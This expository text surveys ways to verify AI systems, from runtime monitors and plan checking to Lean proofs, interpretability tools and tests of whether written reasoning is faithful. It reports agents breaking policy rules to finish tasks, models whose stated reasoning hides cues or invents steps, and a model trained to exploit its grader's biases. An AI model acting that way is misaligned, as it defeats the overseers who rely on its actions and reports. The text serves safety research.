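An agent affects the world only through tool calls, which are requests to other programs. The software that carries out a call can first check it against a formal rule, taking into account everything the agent has done so far. Checking a system this way while it runs is called runtime verification.

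In a simulated shop described by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account. The system prompt says that refunds can go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal anyway. The paper's program, Agent-C, looks up how the customer paid and uses a logic solver to check whether the model's proposed tool call would break the rule. If it would, the model has to generate a different one. Across the paper's tests, Agent-C raised the share of cases in which Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed within the policy from 71.8% to 75.2%.

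Such a check also needs reliable facts. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks that use only the results of real tool calls and the user's messages. An agent therefore can't skip an identity check by claiming to have done it already.

### Soteria, a system that verifies plans

Blocking a forbidden tool call can leave an agent stuck, perhaps after it has done something it cannot undo. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having the agent write a plan that other software verifies before the agent uses any tool.

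The preparation takes a few hours for each kind of work. A language model translates the written policy into logical formulas, and people compare them with the policy clause by clause. One airline rule requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown before it cancels a reservation. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoneFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

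This means that every cancellation *c* must follow a check *c′* confirming that no flight on the same reservation has been flown. Soteria also needs a contract for every tool, stating what the tool requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result.

The plan is a chart of steps joined by tool calls and conditions. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that no path through it breaks a rule. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan looks up a reservation, calculates the hours since the booking, cancels if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise refuses. The two conditions cover every case, so the plan cannot get stuck at that point. But no path includes the required check for flights already flown, so Dafny rejects the plan. The model then receives an error message and tries again, up to eight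 times.

Standard procedures such as cancelling come as ready-made sub-plans with their own contracts. The proof for a larger plan relies only on these contracts, so the plan can be verified piece by piece, which Boiten finds impossible for neural networks. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with the sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks every call before it runs. The monitor blocks the call if adding it to the record of earlier calls would break a formula. The agent can then consult the plan for another way to proceed. Blocking cannot enforce rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. For these rules, Soteria checks that every successful path in the plan includes the action, and when the task ends, it checks for required actions that the agent did not take.

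If every tool meets its contract, the monitor guarantees that no call the agent makes will break a rule, whatever the model generates. He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service, and work with files and documents. For each model, the table gives the percentage of tasks completed without a guardrail, the percentage completed without a guardrail and without breaking a rule, and the percentage completed with Soteria.

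| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 / 34 / 60 | 27 / 20 / 35 | 12 / 2 / 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52 / 28 / 62 | 38 / 34 / 46 | 14 / 2 / 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58 / 30 / 70 | 39 / 32 / 56 | 16 / 5 / 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 / 52 / 88 | 54 / 47 / 90 | 30 / 12 / 19 |

In customer service, every model completed more tasks with Soteria than without it. In the work with files, however, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without guardrails, but broke a rule in eight of those. With Soteria it completed eight and broke no rules. This is a loss only if a task still has value when the agent breaks a rule to finish it. The file results fit less well than the customer-service results with the conclusion by He and colleagues that safety and usefulness need not be traded off. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32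 to $0.80 but lowered the cost of a file task from $0.97 to $0.43.

Soteria's runs broke no rules in any of the tests, but the monitor enforces the same formulas that determine the score. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture everything in the airline's policy.

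The proof before execution contributed less to safety than the monitor did. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with an unverified plan, 10 times with a verified one, and 12 times with a verified plan and sub-plans. Adding the monitor reduced the number of violations to zero. He and colleagues didn't test the monitor without a verified plan, so it's hard to tell how much the proof helped the agent finish its tasks. The ready-made procedures, which the competing methods lacked, may explain part of the improvement.

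Much simpler checks can help too. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short pieces of ordinary code to inspect a call's inputs and the database. These checks raised the number of completed tasks by blocking changes that would have made a task impossible to finish. But rules that are too general can cause false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs and found that generic rules raised an alarm in 29.3% of the harmless ones.

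### Proofs that a computer can check

For some tasks, a model can supply a proof along with its answer. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check it. In Lean, one of the most widely used proof assistants, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes asking Claude to prove that the length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths. Lean accepted the proof. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, so a user can trust the proof without knowing anything about the model.

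OpenAI relied on this on October 6, 2026, when it published mathematical results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The release consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

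The code did not always cover a paper's main result. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's post about the 290 theorems that came with code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

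An author can also leave a marked gap in a Lean proof or add an assumption as a new axiom. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, so a reader can find both quickly. Errors in the kernel are harder to notice, and Xena mentions that Lean has already had one that affected its soundness. Lean has several independently written kernels, so a false proof is less likely to pass them all.

### The formal statement and its meaning

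Even a perfect kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to compare that statement with what the mathematician or engineer meant. In October, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's release, and in November Xena wrote that the necessary tests had still not been done systematically. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people need to check the translations.

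Checking the formal statement can be much easier than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library. A mathematician who knows Lean can read those nine lines without following the proof.

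Small differences in a definition can still change the meaning. Suppose the hospital wants to state that the dose in the summary equals the dose in the notes, and an engineer writes

dose in notes − dose in summary = 0

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 10 − 50 is 0. If the notes list 10 mg and the summary lists 50 mg, the formal statement is true. A proof that the system always satisfies it would be valid, but the patient could still receive five times the right dose.

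Language models also make mistakes when they translate problems into formulas. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, had a model turn a scheduling question into formulas for a solver. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. The model's formulas required each person to be free on at least one of their two days, but left out that they were busy on the other days. A solver could therefore have proposed Monday, when only David is free, without violating any formula. After Zhang and colleagues added the missing conditions, Tuesday was the only solution.

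### The case for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to extend proof checking far beyond mathematics. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that only proof can give reliable protection against AI systems much more capable than people, because testing can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. An untrusted AI would design a program or a machine and prove that it meets a specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof. Important equipment would not run anything without such a proof.

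*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a general design with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted this approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme aims to have AI help experts build the world models, and to use the proofs to control what an AI may do in a particular setting, such as an electricity grid.

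Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the world model it depends on. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their proof covered errors in the code and did not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

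Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the models needed for the most serious threats. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never produce anything harmful, one would have to predict what a new virus does inside a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are missing as well. Google researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand. Even with a perfect proof, a buyer would need to inspect the machine to check that it was the one the proof describes.

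Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark have simpler guarantees in mind. A synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had approved it. The proof would then cover the lock, and the authority would decide which sequences are safe. He added that one can often prove a limit on a system's behaviour without simulating it. For a weight on an ideal spring, the total energy *E* stays constant:

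½mv² + ½kx² = E

Here *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. One critic replied that nobody should expect such neat laws for large neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but said the aim is to keep them within provable limits.

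Omohundro also pointed out that engineers' design rules produce bridges that stand for centuries, and said a proof could show that an AI's design follows those rules. Another critic replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. A proof that the design follows the rules would not prevent this, which is a serious problem for a method meant to stop hostile AI systems.

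The advocates were right that AI would soon become very good at writing proofs, as OpenAI's release showed. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he expected it to help much less with world models and specifications. People also still have to check what the formal statements mean. The guarantees available so far are close to Omohundro's simpler examples. For instance, Soteria's guarantee covers which tools an agent may call and when, but it assumes the tools' effects without verifying them. No comparable guarantee seems to exist for the effects of a general-purpose AI system on the physical world.

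### What the hospital could verify

The hospital could use a grammar to guarantee the form of every summary. It could also write access rules that let the agent open only the current patient's record and send nothing until a doctor has signed it. A monitor like Soteria's could enforce both rules whatever the model generated. The rules would still depend on the records system, because if someone had filed a page under the wrong patient, the agent could read it without breaking either rule.

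Software can partly check citations. The hospital could require every sentence in the summary to cite a paragraph of the notes and include a short quotation from it. Ordinary code can confirm that the paragraph exists and that the quotation matches. It can't confirm that the paragraph supports the sentence, since that depends on what both mean. Another language model could judge this, but it would make mistakes, as the classifiers that label harmful text do.

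Omissions are even harder to detect. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) distinguishes checking the answers a model proposes from showing that it has missed none. If a model asked to solve *x*² = 4 answers 2, substituting 2 into the equation confirms the answer but doesn't reveal that −2 is missing. Algebra can supply the full list of solutions, but Yin argues that completeness can be shown only for properties that someone can specify formally, which excludes open-ended tasks such as diagnosis.

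Part of a discharge summary can be checked like the equation. If the hospital keeps allergies in a coded list, a program can check that every one of them appears in the summary. But most of the record is free text. A nurse might have written on the second night that the patient had been skipping her blood thinner at home because it made her dizzy. A summary that left this out could still have the right format, list the right drugs and cite a real paragraph for every claim. To catch the omission, a checker would have to recognise that this sentence, out of hundreds, changes what the family doctor should do. A rule that the summary must include every sentence in the notes would be easy to verify, but the doctor would then have to read the whole record.

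## How much of a model's computation can be observed and explained?

Checks on the finished text are unlikely to reveal that a summary left out the nurse's remark about the blood thinner. Because the hospital has the model's weights, its engineers could also look for the cause inside the network. They can record every number the model calculates, but researchers can explain only some of these numbers, mostly for short texts.

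### A complete record that is hard to read

Programmers instrument a program by adding code that records what it does while it runs, such as which functions it calls and how long each takes. They can usually understand the record because people wrote and named the functions. If the record has no entry for a function called "check_allergies", an engineer knows to investigate why that function didn't run.

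A language model's computation is just as easy to record. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and each layer outputs 4,096 numbers for every token. For notes of 3,000 tokens, the layers therefore output about 390 million numbers before the summary begins, not counting the intermediate results within each layer. Software can save all of these numbers, but no programmer named them or decided what they should stand for.

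Engineers can record every number in a model, but their tools for interpreting those numbers cover only part of the computation. The label "incomplete computational instrumentation" describes this condition, but it has no settled definition in the research literature. The condition is one practical source of epistemic opacity.

Instrumentation also records only what happens during a run. If nobody uses a word processor's print command, the measuring points in the printing code collect no data. Similarly, activations recorded on ordinary notes don't show what a model would do if a backdoor's trigger appeared.

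A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, are hard to interpret partly because the same ones can represent several concepts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as an interpretable property that a network encodes. Mathematically, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of one or more activations. A neuron, the unit that produces one activation, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers think this happens because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

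Two activations can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

kidney = (1, 0), allergy = (−0.5, 0.87), complaint = (−0.5, −0.87)

Researchers measure a feature by multiplying each activation by the feature's corresponding number and adding the results. If a text concerns only a kidney, the activations are (1, 0) and the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Treating negative values as zero leaves only the kidney feature, which is correct. If the text concerns both a kidney and an allergy, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both features are detectable, but at half strength. A real model may store millions of features in this way, and researchers have to find their directions.

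### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. Suppose the hospital's engineers want to know whether the model's activations indicate that a patient has complained about the staff. They collect notes with and without a complaint, run them through the model, and save the activations from one layer. Then they train the probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest. The probe usually computes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts a complaint if the sum is above a threshold.

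A probe can find information that a model doesn't use and may not even have learned to extract. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

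*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* looks for similar errors in probes by comparing a trained model with copies whose weights are random. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but their advantage over probes trained on 100 random copies was not statistically significant at any layer. Random weights still give each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with favourable reviews.

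Trained models sometimes still do better than random ones in this comparison. When the probes predicted parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. In another test, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. That figure fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. The later layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so the trained layers themselves contributed to the result.

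The hospital could run such a check cheaply. If *B* is the number of random copies, the p-value is

(1 + number of copies on which the probe does at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies and no match among them, this is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses some information. Researchers run the model on one text and save its activations. They then run it on a similar text, replacing the activations at a chosen place with the saved ones. If the output changes to match that of the first run, the activations at that place helped determine it.

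Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a version of this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the researchers suspected that it first identified the state as Texas. To test this, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is good evidence for the intermediate step, although the model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

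A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that does, because other parts of the network may take over when researchers disable a component. Thomas McGrath and others named this the hydra effect. A patch that has an effect can also mislead, because it may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Patching also requires some idea of where to look. Notes of 3,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers give 96,000 combinations of layer and token to test, and about 4.6 billion pairs of combinations. Most behaviours that the hospital cares about are spread across a whole summary, so the engineers would also have to decide which of several hundred output tokens to measure.

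### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that looks for features without being told which ones to expect. It converts a layer's activations *h* into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then calculates an approximation *ĥ* of the original activations from that list. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. A larger λ makes fewer features active at a time, which makes the result easier to read but usually increases the error. Researchers then collect texts that activate a feature and label the feature by what those texts have in common.

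The difference between *h* and *ĥ* has no interpretation, and any behaviour that depends on it stays hidden. The features may also be too narrow. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", but found no feature that was active in all of them, because their tool had split the concept into several more specific features. Specific features can also take over part of a general one, so a feature labelled "U.S. cities" may be inactive for New York and Los Angeles, which an engineer relying on the label would not expect.

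*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some autoencoder features never become active, some duplicate others, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Other researchers have found interpretable-looking features in transformers with random weights, so a plausible label is not enough to show that a model has learned a concept.

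### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder can show which features are active but not how they lead to an answer. For that, Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a particular prompt to a single output token. Building one takes several steps:

1. They train a tool called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. These are the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The transcoder uses features in place of the MLPs' neurons, and the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them.
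2. For each prompt, they add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's result differs from the original, so that the final output matches exactly. They also copy the original attention patterns and keep them fixed.
3. They calculate the contribution of each feature to later ones by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection.
4. They remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
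5. They label the remaining features, group similar ones, and test the suggested mechanism by changing features in the original model.

The contributions to a feature add up. Suppose the input to the "say Austin" feature consists of 2.0 from "Texas", 1.2 from "say a capital", and 0.8 from an error node. The labelled features then explain 3.2 of the 4.0 total, or 80%. If they also explain only 80% of the input to "Texas", the explained share along that path falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, after one more step back, and gaps at further steps reduce it more.

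The graph describes the replacement model, which could produce the same output as the original through different computations. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the mechanisms they found were only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The table gives this estimate and some more exact measurements.

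| Measurement | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a satisfying explanation | About 25% | An informal estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Cases in which the replacement model chose the same next token | 50% | An 18-layer model, on tokens it predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence |
| Input to the important nodes that did not come from error nodes | 80% | One example graph |
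| Influence on the output that could be traced back to the prompt through features | 61% | The same graph |

These figures are from March 2025, and newer tools may cover more. They also measure different things, so they should not be combined into a single percentage of the model that researchers understand. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and listed incompleteness and scale among the open problems.

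Some of the unexplained computation is attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the tokens after "(B)". It did not explain how the model picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. This seriously limits the method's use on a summariser, whose main task is to select the right parts of a long document.

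Error nodes can also hide what caused a behavior. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see the features connected with refusing but could not trace what had activated them. Unusual inputs like this one often matter most for safety.

A graph also leaves out inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can help explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and features for a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppress them. If the model invents a fact about someone, the reason may be that the "can't answer" features stayed off. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, so they already had some idea of what to look for.

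Long outputs also take a long time to analyze. Each graph covers one output token, and Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get a clear overall picture of it. At one hour per token, a summary of 300 tokens would take 300 hours. The engineers could select a few important tokens, but an omission has no token to select, so they would have to guess where the missing sentence should have been.

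### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model used to answer questions about the network, such as what would happen if someone changed a particular activation. An explanation's error is the average difference between its answers and those obtained from the network itself. With these definitions, one can distinguish four kinds of failure.

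Estimation error comes from limited data and chance. If the hospital's engineers tested 1,000 features for a connection with complaints at a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would seem connected even if none were. More data, repeated runs and a correction for the number of tests can reduce this error.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. The engineers might assume that one feature decides whether a drug appears in the summary, when the model combines the dose, the date and the ward. More data would not help, because no single-feature explanation could describe that combination. They would see a large remaining error and have to allow more complicated explanations.

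Researchers sometimes measure one thing and report another. For example, a probe that accurately detects complaints doesn't justify reporting that the model "takes complaints into account".

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. It is the most serious of these problems because it can remain even when an explanation predicts every observation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the remaining explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily.

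### Two circuits for one function

The logical function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One circuit for XOR calculates "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another calculates "A and not B" and "B and not A", and outputs 1 if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output of either circuit |
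|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These circuits give the same outputs, but they would break in different ways. If someone forced "A and B" to stay at 0, the circuit that uses it would give the wrong answer when both inputs are 1. The other circuit would still work because it has no such component.

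A network's activations do not always show which circuit it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every possible circuit. They found 85 different parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each part, there were on average 535.8 ways to assign logical operations to its neurons that agreed with all the activations.

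They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even an experiment that intervenes in the network can support two incompatible explanations.

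The ambiguity increased with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but beyond four functions the change was no longer statistically significant.

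These numbers make the practical problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm, and an engineer might not mind that difference. The networks are also tiny and have no attention layers. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the ambiguity should disappear.

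More varied experiments can sometimes rule out competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the output for every input. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. But setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1 even though B is still 0, so B alone can't explain the output. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone, which leaves only the circuit with both components.

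It is obvious which experiments to run in this example, but in a large model a duplicate pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which intervention will expose it. The hospital's engineers might find and disable a component that makes the model omit nurses' remarks, then discover that another component omits them from weekend notes, which have a different layout.

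### Why finding nothing proves little

Finding a feature and failing to find one are not equally informative. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains this with a simple result about probes. Let φ(s) be the model's activations for a text *s*, and let *p* be whatever a probe calculates from them. For two texts *s*₁ and *s*₂:

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

A probe's result depends only on the activations, so if its results differ, the activations must differ too. But a probe may give the same result for different activations. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) for notes that mention a complaint and (2, −1) for notes that don't. A probe that uses only the first number gives 2 for both. The model could still use the second number to describe the patient's injuries in milder words, as in the earlier example of an unknown failure mode.

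Mahran notes that a probe can show that something is absent if it loses no information about the activations. The complete record meets this condition, but it doesn't solve the hospital's problem. Almost any difference between two sets of notes changes some of the 390 million numbers, so a difference in the record doesn't show that the model treats complaints specially. Tools make the record readable by discarding most of it, and the discarded part could contain the defect.

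A positive result shows only that the model's activations distinguish two texts, which they might do simply because the texts contain different words.

An unsuccessful search can still be some evidence of absence, depending on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the model has a certain defect, and their tools would find it 25% of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to

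(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

If the tools would find it 90% of the time, the probability would fall to about 1.1%. Engineers can estimate the success rate for a known defect by planting it in a test model and searching for it. They can't do this for a failure mode that nobody has identified, so present tools cannot rule one out. Lindsey and colleagues say of their own method that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards believing that a model is safe.

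### The model's own explanations

It would be much easier to ask the model, or to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer, by asking a question with and without a cue that points to one option. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

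In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and others arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often for new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic did a similar experiment with models trained to reason at length. They inserted hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning usually did not mention it.

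In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and others found unfaithful reasoning without planting any cue in the prompts. They asked models whether one thing was greater than another, then swapped the two and asked again. The models sometimes said yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. At least one argument must have been wrong, and the pattern suggests that a tendency to say yes came before the arguments.

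Attribution graphs have shown how a model can write out a calculation that did not produce its answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the prompt contained a suggested answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from it to invent an intermediate result. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the user has suggested 4, a model that works backwards will write 0.8 as the result of the step before, so that the calculation appears to lead to 4.

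Written reasoning still has some value despite these results. A model can easily use a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it may need written steps for a long calculation, because each forward pass can do only a limited amount of work and every new token becomes input for the next pass. Researchers can test this by deleting part of the reasoning or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the model is using the text, although the text may still omit other influences.

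Mahran proves that if a model's internal state is the same for two inputs, its answers to questions about them must also be the same, so even a model that reports its state accurately can't indicate that the inputs differ. If a hospital's model treats two abbreviations as the same drug, asking it about each one separately won't reveal the confusion. Someone who can tell the drugs apart has to compare the answers.

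Comparing the reasoning with records the model doesn't control is more reliable. Mahran proves that a model that can manipulate one source of information can hide only what all the other sources fail to distinguish, provided someone checks the sources for consistency. Suppose the reasoning includes a claim that the model consulted the current medication list. A false claim would be easy to detect because the log of tool calls records whether the model opened the list, but the log can't show whether the model used the list's contents.

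### What partial explanations are good for

Many interpretability researchers accept these limits but argue that an explanation can be useful without being complete or unique. A mechanic can find a leaking hose without understanding every part of the car. Méloux and colleagues also consider this pragmatic view, which holds that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model.

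Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that when Claude 3.5 Haiku invented the title of a paper by a real researcher, the familiar name had suppressed the model's features for being unable to answer. Changing such features could make the model act as though it knew something it didn't, or as though it didn't know something it did. This gives developers a specific place to intervene, which a test that only counted false answers would not.

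Partial tools may also reveal failures that nobody expected. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the program that scored its answers. The features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, although the team had expected them to be active only where the biases were relevant. The team suggests that auditors could look for other features that are permanently tied to the assistant in this way. They already knew that this model had a hidden goal, so the result doesn't show how often such a search would succeed on an ordinary model.

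The hospital could try some of this itself. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. The hospital would need a transcoder that fits its model, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that training one can be expensive. A transcoder made for the original model might fit the fine-tuned version less well.

Suppose a graph suggests that the model gives too little weight to remarks in the nursing notes. The engineers could strengthen the relevant feature, or fine-tune the model on examples where such remarks matter. They could then compare the old and new versions on several hundred sets of notes they had not used before. If the new version omits fewer important remarks and does not make more mistakes of other kinds, the repair has worked, at least for similar notes. This conclusion depends on the comparison,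 so it would hold even if the graph were only one of many possible explanations.

The same comparison covers only the omissions and mistakes that the reviewers know to look for. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. Engineers who traced one omission to its cause and corrected it could easily come to trust the model more, although they would have learned very little about the rest of what it does.

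## Can an explanation support a guarantee?

An explanation of one omission would be more useful to the hospital's engineers if it also helped them prove something about all the other notes. Most verifiers use no information about what a network has learned, so they have to allow for every way its parts might interact. Someone who knows the algorithm the network has learned can rule out many of those interactions and write a shorter proof.

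### How an explanation shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each model has a single attention layer and no MLPs, and it reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a model on all of them. Doing so proves the model's exact accuracy, but every extra number in the input list multiplies the computation by at least 64.

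To find something shorter, the researchers first worked out how the models do the task. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 with each step up in size, and the softmax turns this into a weight about 3.4 times as large. The model then copies the numbers it attends to into its output scores, in proportion to their weights. For the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the weight of 50 is

3.4 / (3.4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.53

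so 50 wins even though 49 appears three times.

One of the proofs uses only the general shape of this account, in which the output depends on a weighted average of what each number contributes. For a list such as 50, 12, 31, 7, the proof only has to check simpler lists that contain 50, the final 7, and either 12 or 31. If the model gets all of those right, it also gets the original list right. This proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input. It certifies an accuracy of only 95.3%, partly because it assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

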